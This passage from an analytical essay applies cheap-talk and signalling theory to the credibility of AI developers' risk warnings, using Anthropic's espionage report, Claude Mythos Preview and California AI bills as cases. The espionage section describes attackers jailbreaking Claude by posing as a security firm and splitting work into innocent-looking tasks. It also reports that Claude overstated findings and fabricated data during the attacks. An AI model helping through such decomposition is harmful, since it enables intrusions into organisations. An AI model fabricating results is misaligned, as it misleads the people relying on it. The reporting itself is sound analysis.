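The calculation above takes the source's habits as given. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked what a source will choose to say when it knows that listeners will allow for its motives. They studied what economists now call cheap talk, statements that a source loses nothing by making and that nobody can check. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired an error in one of the proofs, but the result still holds.

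In the standard example, the size of a danger is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The source knows θ. The listener doesn't, and has to choose how strongly to respond, a. The listener wants the response to match the danger, while the source wants it to be stronger by an amount b, its bias:

listener's loss = (a − θ)²

source's loss = (a − θ − b)²

The source and its listeners both know b. Suppose that b is 0.1 and the danger is 0.5, so the source wants a response of 0.6. If listeners believed exact figures, the source would report 0.6. Listeners would learn to subtract 0.1, the source would then report 0.7, and so on. Listeners therefore can't trust exact figures, but they can trust rougher statements, because switching to a more alarming one would provoke a stronger response than the source wants.

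With a bias of 0.1, only two messages remain credible: "low" for dangers below 0.3 and "high" for those above. A listener who hears "low" responds at the middle of that range, 0.15, and one who hears "high" responds at 0.65. A source that sees a danger of exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. It prefers "low" for any smaller danger and "high" for any larger one, so it has no reason to lie and listeners can believe it.

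The number of distinct messages that can survive is the largest whole number N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1

*Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (Kishishita and Tsujita, 2026) uses this result to study how firms should assess their employees, and also gives a formula for the uncertainty that remains after the message. The table applies both formulas, measuring uncertainty as variance.

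| Bias (b) | Messages that survive | Dividing lines | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

A source with a bias of 0.25 or more would give the same warning whatever it had seen, so listeners learn nothing from it. Bias reduces how much listeners learn, but it does not mislead them on average at any level.

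The messages also differ in precision. With a bias of 0.02, the mildest covers a band only 0.04 wide, while the most serious covers everything from 0.64 to 1. A source that leans towards alarm can therefore describe small dangers precisely but large ones only vaguely. The pattern reverses for a source that leans towards reassurance, so a developer that people suspect of protecting its sales could be quite precise about grave dangers.

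The source suffers from this vagueness too. Wolitzky's MIT course notes on cheap talk (*Lecture 4*, 2024) show that the source's expected loss equals the listener's plus b², where b is the source's bias. A company that wanted policy to fit the facts would therefore gain if people knew its bias was small, but it can't convince them by saying so, because a company with a large bias would say the same.

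Wolitzky also describes an outcome called babbling, which is always possible. Listeners ignore the source, so it has no reason to choose its words carefully, which gives listeners good reason to ignore it. Theorists usually assume that people will settle on the most informative outcome available, which seems optimistic for a polarised legislature. A senator who has stopped listening to Anthropic may be behaving rationally, and another statement from Anthropic would not change that by itself.

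### Advice against the adviser's own leaning

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert worked out how a rational decision-maker should use imperfect advice. He found that consulting a biased adviser can make sense even when it is no easier than consulting a neutral one. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's argument to foreign policy and explains that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. In the first model, the reluctant company's warning has the same effect and is worth more than the university's.

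Newspaper endorsements show the effect. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that an endorsement of a Democrat moved voters less when it came from a left-leaning paper than from a neutral or right-leaning one. Endorsements of Republicans likewise moved voters less when they came from right-leaning papers. According to Brown University's summary of the research, *Endorsements matter but voters are wise to media bias* (2011), the Dallas Morning News persuaded less than 1 per cent of its readers to switch to George W. Bush in his contest with Al Gore. The Denver Post, which had only a 35 per cent predicted chance of endorsing Gore, persuaded about 3 per cent when it endorsed him. Even a surprising endorsement moved few people, though changing a vote is harder than changing an estimate of risk.

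An adviser can also be too biased to be useful. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) builds on Calvert's model. An example with invented numbers shows how much bias is too much. A minister leans towards allowing a new AI model and values it at 0.3, plus an unknown effect that is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. A mildly hostile adviser, who values the model at −0.2 plus the same effect, objects whenever the effect is below 0.2. The average effect in those cases is −0.4, which outweighs the minister's 0.3, so the minister takes the objection seriously. An adviser who starts at −0.5 objects whenever the effect is below 0.5. The average effect is then only −0.25, so the minister allows the model despite the objection.

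*The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (Suen, 2004) finds that advisers are of little use to people when they are too quick to recommend the opposite of what those people already planned to do. People prefer like-minded advisers, whose advice tends to reinforce their existing beliefs.

Letterie and Swank also consider a policymaker who has to win over a sceptical parliament. The policymaker often does better to choose an adviser whose views are closer to parliament's, even if that means learning less. By this reasoning, a legislature that doubts the dangers of AI would take a warning more seriously from a company that had fought regulation than from Anthropic.

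Having no financial interest doesn't solve the problem either. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that people in a dispute believe a mediator's warning that their opponent will fight when the mediator is on their side. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had an envoy warn Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig's sympathies were with Britain, and General Galtieri did not believe it. Kydd argues that even a neutral mediator would have had trouble, because someone who only wants to prevent war has a reason to tell each side that the other will fight.

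A charity devoted to preventing AI catastrophe is in much the same position as Kydd's neutral mediator. It has no shares to protect, but it wants caution so badly that sceptics may suspect it of overstating the danger. A developer has one advantage over the charity when it gives the same warning, because its business shows that it wants AI to succeed.

### How discounting can lead to more alarm

Leicht fears that if people give less weight to Anthropic's findings, the company will have a reason to publish more alarming ones to compensate, and people will then discount those as well. He describes this incentive but does not show that Anthropic has acted on it.

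The two-message example shows where such a spiral could end. Suppose listeners at first take "high" to mean any danger above 0.5. A source with a bias of 0.1 will then say "high" whenever the danger is above 0.4. Once listeners notice, they respond less strongly to the word, and the source starts using it from 0.35, then from 0.325. Each step is half the size of the last, and the process settles at 0.3. The word has lost some of its force but is still useful. If the bias is 0.25, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25, then to 0.125, and continues towards zero, until the source is warning about everything. Leicht's feedback therefore makes warnings useless only when the source's bias is large.

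People usually have some reason not to exaggerate, since they dislike lying and may get caught. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this as a penalty that rises more and more steeply with the size of the lie. In the model, the source still nearly always claims more than the truth, and listeners scale its claims down accordingly. If listeners expect exaggeration, they will take an honest company's plain statement of a serious danger to mean a smaller one, so the company may feel that it has to exaggerate to give the right impression.

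Kartik also finds that the most serious cases bunch together at the top of the scale, where no stronger language is left to tell them apart. Losing detail there does the most damage if the aim is to identify a warning shot. A company that has already described several incidents as unprecedented will struggle to convince people that the next one really is.

Some listeners don't discount a warning at all. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, model a mixed audience on a scale with no upper limit. Sophisticated listeners work out the truth from the inflated message, while credulous ones take it literally and respond more strongly than the source would like. If the source cares only about the average response, it can inflate its message just enough to get the average it wants. A press release could therefore frighten much of the public while specialists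 in Washington discounted it.

### Evidence, reputation and cost

Both models assume that a warning comes without evidence, but a developer can often provide some. Suppose an alarm-seeking company's warning has raised the lawmaker's estimate to 21 per cent, and the university laboratory then runs its own test and confirms the danger. The estimate rises to 83 per cent, but only if the laboratory's mistakes are independent of the company's. Rerunning the company's flawed test would raise the estimate very little.

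If a source can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, listeners can learn from its silence. They assume that a company with good results would publish them, so a company that hides its results looks as if it has bad ones. Even a company with middling results therefore does better to publish. Economists call this unravelling. It depends on listeners knowing that the evidence exists, and they often don't when studies are unregistered or usage records are private.

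Governments can also consult other people, though more advice isn't always better. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) considers a leader choosing between an ally who knows less and a better-informed adviser who is more biased. A regulator choosing between an academic and a developer faces roughly the same choice. If the leader consults both and the informed adviser becomes more biased, it can be best to drop the ally, because this keeps the informed adviser truthful. The leader should replace the informed adviser only if the bias grows larger still.

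Listeners can also judge a source by its record. *Good Lies* (2019) models an expert who advises the same person twice. After the first round of advice, the person learns the truth and revises their views of the expert's competence and integrity.

To see the effect of such a record in the first model, suppose that a lawmaker thinks a company is equally likely to be an alarm-seeker or as neutral as the university laboratory. One confirmed false alarm raises the probability that it is an alarm-seeker to 89 per cent. A correct warning doesn't lower that probability, because both kinds of company would have given it. The probability does fall each time the company could have raised the alarm over a harmless AI system and didn't. Starting from 50 per cent, it drops to 39 per cent after the first occasion and to about 9 per cent after the fifth. A developer that wants people to believe its warnings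 should therefore take particular care to publish its reassuring results.

Listeners often never learn whether a warning was right. If a company warns of a danger and engineers fix it in time, no disaster follows, and the warning may look like a false alarm. When a danger turns out to be imaginary, people may not be able to tell whether the warning came from bad motives or bad tests.

A source can also back its words with a costly signal, an action that would not be worth taking if the words were false. Kydd's example is a government that mobilises its army to show that it is willing to fight. A developer's signal must cost more than a company inventing the danger would pay. If being believed is worth $1 billion to such a company, a delay that costs $100 million proves little, but a $2 billion delay would be irrational unless the company really was afraid. The cost need not be related to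 the danger. Kartik cites earlier work on "burned money", which found that a source able to impose large enough costs on itself can reveal everything it knows.

Amodei appeals to this logic when he lists Anthropic's sacrifices. But a costly signal persuades only if outsiders can see the sacrifice and are confident that the company did not benefit from it in some other way. Holding back Mythos cost Anthropic months of revenue, but it also advertised how powerful the model was. Supporting rules that would burden the company raises the same doubt if those rules would burden its rivals more. Even a convincing signal shows only that the company believes its own warning, which could still be wrong.

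### When listeners disagree about the motive

So far one lawmaker has represented every audience, but different audiences attribute different motives to the same company. *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (2025), by Richard Suen, who did not write the 2004 article, models people who learn from a long series of reports that may all lean the same way. Random errors cancel out over time but a constant bias remains, so people eventually learn the sum of the truth and the bias and cannot separate the two.

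Suppose a company's reports rate the danger from AI at 8 out of 10 on average. A lawmaker who trusts the company might conclude that the real danger is 7 and the exaggeration 1. Another might conclude that the danger is 3 and the exaggeration 5. A hundred more reports averaging 8 would fit both views equally well, and the disagreement could last even if the company had never exaggerated.

A warning may even make some listeners less worried. Richard Suen calls people "defiant" learners if they expect a source to exaggerate most when the truth is least impressive, so that a striking report makes them less convinced. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) discusses a similar puzzle, in which a candidate's supporters like the candidate even more after hearing something negative. Psychologists sometimes attribute this to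 motivated reasoning, but the paper shows that it can arise in a model of rational voters. Such reversals can also follow from Bayes' rule. If a lawmaker thinks a company would warn about 50 per cent of real dangers and 60 per cent of imaginary ones, a warning lowers the lawmaker's estimate that the danger is real from 10 per cent to about 8.5 per cent.

A developer's credibility may differ between audiences, and an action that raises it with one can lower it with another. Supporters of regulation could see Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action as a sign of sincere concern because it cost so much, while opponents could see it as proof that the company had an agenda all along.

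## How real warnings were received, and what experiments show

Two of Anthropic's warnings show how discounting works in practice. The first was its November 2025 report on the espionage campaign, very little of which outsiders could check. The second was its April 2026 warning about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, and outsiders could check a good deal of that. A speech had already led people to argue about the company's motives before it issued either warning.

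### Jack Clark's speech

In October 2025 Jack Clark told a conference in Berkeley that he was optimistic about how far AI would go but also "deeply afraid". In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light expecting a pile of clothes on a chair and finds a real creature. He based his view on a decade of watching models improve with more computing power, and on tests in which Anthropic's newest model showed more signs of being aware of its own situation.

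The end of the speech caused the political trouble. Clark said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", that some crisis would surely come, and that a transparency regime should exist before it did. He urged people to force companies like his to publish data on whatever worried them, such as jobs, children's mental health or misbehaving models. Listeners who trusted Clark would hear a sensible plan for an emergency, but others could conclude that his company planned to profit from a scare. David Sacks accused Anthropic of this within days.

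Clark answered that Anthropic had supported SB 53, California's transparency law, because its requirements were light and it would "generate valuable evidence for future rules at the federal level". His answer was conciliatory, but it also confirmed that the company expected transparency to lead to more regulation.

Most of Clark's defenders argued that he was sincere. In *AI #138 Part 2*, Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thought nobody would publish something that sounded so strange to ordinary people unless they believed it. Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2025), drew on years of judging corporate spin and also concluded, in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, that Clark and Dario Amodei "aren't faking it".

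Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, raised a concern about bias that applies even if AI safety staff are sincere. He asked how safety organisations could protect their technical work if their staff all filtered evidence in the same way, and how many of their employees put the chance of catastrophe below 10 per cent. Mowshowitz disputed much of Krishnan's account but thought it a far better way to disagree than Sacks's. Samuel Marks of Anthropic later said that concern at the company generally rises with seniority. This suggests that Krishnan had a point about the staff, though they may share a belief because the evidence for it is good.

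Clark's speech mostly described his beliefs and expectations, so little in it could settle the argument. One forecast did hold up. He had said that AI systems were starting to write useful parts of their successors' code and would write more of it. By 2026, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, they were writing most of the code at major AI companies.

### The espionage report

A month after the speech, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation that the company had detected in mid-September and attributed with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few. They tricked Claude into helping by posing as a security firm and splitting the work into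 tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The company believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention.

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, responded by calling for tougher regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that LeCun thought the real aim was to shut out open-source competitors. LeCun had an interest of his own, because Meta had released many of its models openly.

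Security specialists had a more practical complaint. Anthropic published no "indicators of compromise", the digital traces that companies reporting an attack usually release so that others can check whether the same hackers have been in their systems. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes one consultant's verdict of "90% Flex 10% Value" and another specialist's complaint that readers could verify very little. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the researcher Daniel Card called the whole thing "a marketing stunt", and that Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, doubted that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could.

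The company's past statements made matters worse. The Stack quoted Clark's "mysterious creature" as an example of Anthropic's colourful communications. It also recalled that in 2024 the company's head of security claimed an earlier Claude model could find complex flaws in software. An outside researcher found that the model had apparently invented both the flaw in the security head's example and the fix. Readers who remembered that episode had good reason to be careful with the new report, whatever they thought about regulation.

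The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its report's claim that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" during the attack. It had meant thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person, but the error exaggerated the most dramatic part of the story. Leicht argued that in a polarised setting the evidence for a warning shot has to be "ironclad", and Anthropic's error gave opponents something easy to criticise first.

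LeCun's accusation doesn't fit the document very well, because Anthropic did not ask for any law in the full version. It recommended better safeguards, more sharing of information about threats, and the use of AI for defence, for which it called Claude's abilities "crucial". That sounds more like marketing than lobbying, but the company also disclosed that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" during the attacks, which would be unusual in marketing.

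Other evidence supports the general claim that state-linked hackers were using AI. In October, the security firm Volexity had published a report on another group, which it was highly confident used language models. That report included the technical detail that Anthropic left out. OpenAI had also described suspected Chinese hackers using its models. According to Fox in *5 Takes on Mythos*, the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science by an international panel, moved from discussing hypothetical cyber risks to discussing real ones. Its examples included state-level attackers using AI for "semi-autonomous" operations.

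None of this confirms the 80 to 90 per cent figure. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* found that specialists disagreed about how much the AI had done alone, and Anthropic held the logs that could have settled the question. The company said it had notified the authorities and shared information with affected organisations, so a few people may have been able to check more. Everyone else had to decide how far to trust the company, and many based that decision on what they already thought of its politics.

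### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to selected organisations, which would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* lists Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia among the first members. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of its models.

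Some institutions, including German banks, took the warning seriously at once, and the banks consulted the authorities about the risks. Fortune's *Anthropic Mythos cybersecurity capabilities highlight problem of AI's concentration of power* (2026) reported that Yoshua Bengio called for international coordination and a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration.

Others suspected a sales pitch. Critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes as promoting products as so good that they are bad. According to Telecomlive's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*, LeCun called the affair "BS from self-delusion" in response to a post by AISLE, an AI security company. AISLE had said that smaller, cheaper models could reproduce much of what Anthropic had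 shown. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who similarly said that nobody needed Mythos to find the flaws it had found.

The restricted release also made the claim harder to check. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, quoted a reader of Anthropic's report who thought it "smells overhyped" because outsiders could not evaluate the model. A company that holds back a dangerous product gives up sales, which makes its warning more believable, but it also denies access to most of the people who could confirm the danger.

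Several outsiders did get access, and their results varied with the task. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model in simulated attacks. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes "a step up over previous frontier models", with significant improvement on multi-step attacks. But the institute could not tell whether Mythos could seriously threaten well-defended systems. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, led with that limitation and said the question was still open. Both descriptions of the test were accurate, but readers could be reassured or alarmed depending on which one they read.

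Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos to find 271 security flaws before one release, according to Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026). A few months earlier, volunteers who maintained free software had mostly regarded AI bug reports as a nuisance, because a plausible but wrong report takes seconds to produce and hours to check. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Willison, 2026) quotes Mozilla on how quickly this changed: "Suddenly, the bugs are very good".

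In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, however, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already searched the code with other AI tools, and their lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than those tools.

### What Epoch AI found

In June the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The paper distinguishes finding a flaw in software from exploiting it to break in, two skills that much of the debate had conflated.

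For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index and fitted a trend line to the scores of models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent interval: three to thirteen months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some people had called its equal, was about three months ahead (interval: one to five months). The interval for Mythos is wide, and some of the scores came from the developers' own tests, but even three months, the low end of that interval, would be a noticeable jump.

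The review also explained why informed people had disagreed. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. Many of the first comparisons also used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, so a large difference in ability barely showed until harder tests came out. On this point, many of the sceptics had reasoned properly from poor evidence.

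Mythos's ability to find flaws was harder to assess. At 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws rose to about 2.4 times the 2025 average in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had just given these and other companies a great deal of free computing to search for flaws. If older models would have found most of the same flaws with as much computing, the surge came from the extra computing. AISLE's results and the curl case suggest this, although recognising a flaw that Anthropic has already publicised may be easier than discovering it. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos mainly raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws were serious. Those improvements can still matter a lot, because checking reports takes skilled people's time.

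Anthropic claimed a leap in the model's ability both to discover flaws and to exploit them. The evidence supports the claim about exploitation well and the claim about discovery only in part. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", and that making them widely available would probably force companies to fix flaws much faster.

### Did the checks change anyone's mind?

They seem to have helped people who were undecided about the model, but done much less for people who mainly doubted the company. Soon after the announcement, Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos #3* that key people now believed the warning and that the major players seemed to be cooperating. He also argued that Mythos was roughly what one should expect from a larger model after that much time, rather than simply accepting Anthropic's framing. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and had presented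 an alarming video about Mythos, became less sure. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put himself at "50/50" on the question.

In a speech at the UN's Open Source Week 2026, LeCun still called fears about AI overblown and linked them to an effort to regulate open-source AI out of existence, according to Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture in August, two months after Epoch's review, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

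Cal Newport then turned to another Anthropic report, about AI systems that might design their own successors. The blog post *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* quotes him calling the report "doom trolling". He argued that Anthropic seemed to favour a worldwide pause but, on a closer reading, would keep going for as long as its least cautious rivals did. A test of what Mythos can do is irrelevant to that objection.

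It also would not satisfy Ivan Sascha Sheehan, a public affairs dean at the University of Baltimore. In *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest*, published in RealClearMarkets before the Mythos announcement, he accepted that advanced AI carries risks. But he was troubled that strict regulation would suit a rich company that could afford to comply, so that its altruism and its interests were "aligned a bit too neatly". Better evidence of danger would strengthen the case for regulation without reducing this suspicion.

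Anthropic also used the warning to argue for new laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview had made the risks undeniable and that it was time to go beyond transparency to binding rules. He proposed requiring outside testing of the most powerful models for four dangers, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and letting the government block unsafe releases. The company promised "substantial financial backing" for its proposals. Clark had described a similar sequence. Making policy this way is reasonable if the evidence is sound, but it also gives people who distrust Anthropic a reason to look for the political purpose behind its next report.

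### Experiments with scientists who take sides

These cases can't show how much of the distrust came from Anthropic's politics, because the same critics were also reacting to missing evidence, commercial motives and Clark's style. Experiments can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. The two most relevant experiments are about scientists and a scientific journal.

*Nature*, a leading scientific journal, endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. The following summer, Floyd Jiuyun Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans for an online experiment, which he published in 2023 as *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. He randomly assigned some of them to read about the endorsement and the others to read something about the journal that was unrelated to politics. He then asked how much they trusted *Nature* and offered them articles about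 covid.

Among Donald Trump's supporters, reading about the endorsement caused a large fall in trust in *Nature* and cut requests for its covid articles by more than a third. The fall in requests is especially useful evidence, because some people will express distrust in a survey without acting on it. Trump supporters' trust in scientists generally also fell. Biden's supporters trusted the journal slightly more, but the change was mostly not statistically significant. The endorsement had little effect on opinions of either candidate.

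John Kotcher and colleagues had found a much milder result in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist. The mildest only reported a finding, and others described the risks, weighed possible solutions or called for action in general terms. In the two strongest, the scientist supported a specific policy, either limits on carbon dioxide from power plants or more nuclear power stations.

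The scientist's credibility was about equally high in five of the six groups and suffered only when he called for more nuclear power. Trust in climate scientists as a whole did not differ significantly between the groups. With about 206 people in each group, a comparison of two groups has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The study would therefore probably have detected a large loss of credibility, but could have missed a modest one.

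The two findings are compatible because the scientist and the journal did different things. Someone who supports limits on carbon dioxide takes a position on one question, and listeners may think it follows from the science. Endorsing a presidential candidate means backing everything the candidate stands for, and it puts the source on the opposite side from half the country. But the nuclear result shows that advocating a policy can also hurt a scientist's credibility. The effect seems to depend on which policy a source supports, and perhaps on whether listeners expected that source to support it.

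Later work supports the idea that partisanship reduces credibility. In *Politicized Scientists* (2024), Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg asked about 4,000 Americans to rate the credibility of invented academics whose social media posts differed politically. People found the neutral academics most credible. The stronger an academic's political views, the less credible people found them, particularly people on the opposite side. This was a new experiment on individual academics, not a repeat of Zhang's.

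On this evidence, Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 should have reduced trust in the company less than support for a candidate would. But neither Zhang nor Kotcher's team tested a company that sells the thing it is warning about. Kotcher's scientist had nothing to sell. *Nature* has a commercial publisher, but Zhang did not vary what it stood to gain, and readers had no obvious reason to think that a Biden victory would increase its revenue. An AI developer may have a financial interest in a law it supports, which could make policy advocacy more damaging for a company than for a scientist. Advocacy could also be less damaging for a company, if people already assume that companies lobby for their own benefit and think no worse of one that does.

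Researchers could test this by giving participants the same report of a dangerous AI model and randomly varying whether it came from a university or a developer, and whether that source had stayed out of politics, supported a safety law or backed a candidate. They would then ask participants how likely they thought the danger was, and offer them the full report to see who wanted it. Comparing the results would show how much a developer's commercial interest reduces its credibility, and whether that interest increases the credibility lost through political activity.

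### How much trust the companies start with

AI companies have less public trust to lose than scientists do. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 59 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. So did 55 per cent of the AI experts surveyed, so the distrust isn't simply a result of knowing too little about the technology. A Gallup survey the same year found that 31 per cent of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, up ten points from 2023.

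Distrust of AI did not yet follow party lines in 2025. In October, Mowshowitz wrote that polls on AI issues consistently showed almost no partisan split, and that many of Trump's strongest supporters were very worried. Trust in the government's handling of AI was more partisan. In a Pew survey that year, 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats.

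These polls covered companies or the government in general, so they can't show whether the public thinks Anthropic is more honest than Meta, or has noticed Anthropic's political work. If most people haven't noticed it, that work may so far have reduced Anthropic's credibility mainly among the officials, rivals and commentators who follow AI closely. This group is small but includes many of the people who would have to act on a warning.

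## When a developer supports regulation of its own industry

A company that supports a bill to regulate its own industry gives it industry cover, a form of political protection that campaigners cannot provide. Opponents find it harder to call a law ruinous when a firm that would have to obey it says it can comply. The endorsement also suggests that the company is sincere about the dangers it describes, because it would bear part of the law's cost.

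A company that supports regulation of its own industry may expect to benefit from it. The new rules might hurt its rivals more than they hurt it, or a mild law might prevent a stricter one. Outsiders can't tell from the endorsement alone whether the company expects such a benefit.

### How a burden can pay

George Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, argued that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A protective rule is worth a lot to a few firms and costs each member of the public very little, so the firms lobby harder than the public does. Steven Salop and David Scheffman (1983) added in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a firm can profit even from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as the rule raises its competitors' costs more.

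Suppose that a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year in tests, staff and lawyers. A large developer with 100 million subscribers pays 20 cents for each of them, while a small one with 2 million subscribers pays $10. If the small developer gives up, and the large one can then charge 50 cents more without losing customers, the large one collects an extra $50 million and ends up $30 million better off. In general,

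gain from the law = price rise × number of subscribers − compliance cost

If the law exempts the small developer, that developer stays in the market and keeps the price down, so the large developer loses $20 million with no higher price to offset it.

A developer can also benefit from supporting a law that prevents a more expensive one. If it sees a 30 per cent chance of a later law costing it $200 million, its expected cost is $60 million. A federal law that rules out the later one and costs the developer $20 million would save it an expected $40 million, even if the federal law doesn't hurt its rivals.

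A company's support for a law is good evidence of sincerity only when the company expects the law to leave it worse off.

The usual name for this mixture of motives comes from Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists wanted to ban Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it sent them customers. A politician could please both groups while citing only the moral argument. Yandle's groups were separate people, but an AI developer can have both motives at once, and its executives may not know which is stronger.

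Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts mostly feared that regulatory capture would leave the United States with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily. Fifteen said companies could gain influence through agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems and remedies officials consider. Thirteen named advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine control of the information that officials receive. Seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned deference to high-status companies.

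Anthropic is usually accused of wanting heavy rules that only rich companies can afford. These opinions come from a small group, but they broaden that charge, because a law that serves the industry it regulates can also be a light one.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and let the state's attorney general sue them. Anthropic declined to support the bill as first written. In a letter that July, it asked legislators to drop a proposed new agency and to have the state punish companies after a catastrophe rather than enforce detailed rules beforehand. Legislators accepted several of Anthropic's requests. In August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. OpenAI still opposed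 the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September.

Anthropic's amendments would have lowered its own costs along with everyone else's, so self-interest could explain them. They could also reflect the view that nobody yet knew enough to write good detailed rules. The company then supported the bill more than its main rival did, but its support was late and hesitant, so it gave the bill little political protection.

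Anthropic's conduct in 2025 is harder to explain as an attempt to escape state rules, because its CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed a proposal by Republicans in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he argued that the ban would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. He wanted a federal law requiring developers to disclose how they test for serious risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published such information, but he thought companies might lose the incentive to do so as their models grew more powerful.

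Three months later Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* summarises the bill as requiring large developers to publish safety policies and risk analyses, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom signed the bill three weeks after the endorsement. It was also much milder than SB 1047, so nobody can say how much Anthropic's support helped it become law.

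That October, two weeks after the signing, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture and said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied publicly that SB 53 exempted companies below the $500 million threshold, and that Anthropic sold to tens of thousands of start-ups and had no reason to harm them.

Amodei's argument fits the text of SB 53 better than Sacks's does. In the example above, the large developer profits because the law drives the small one out, and SB 53's revenue threshold prevents that. The law could still raise costs for large rivals with laxer safety practices, but the biggest ones had already made voluntary commitments to safety testing. Sacks has a stronger case about where regulation is heading, because Jack Clark had said that he expected transparency to produce evidence for further rules, and nothing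 guarantees that later rules will spare small companies.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is not strong evidence of sacrifice, because the bill mostly required the company to keep doing what it already did. Its opposition to the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws is a better sign of sincerity, because the ban would have freed it from obligations.

### The June framework

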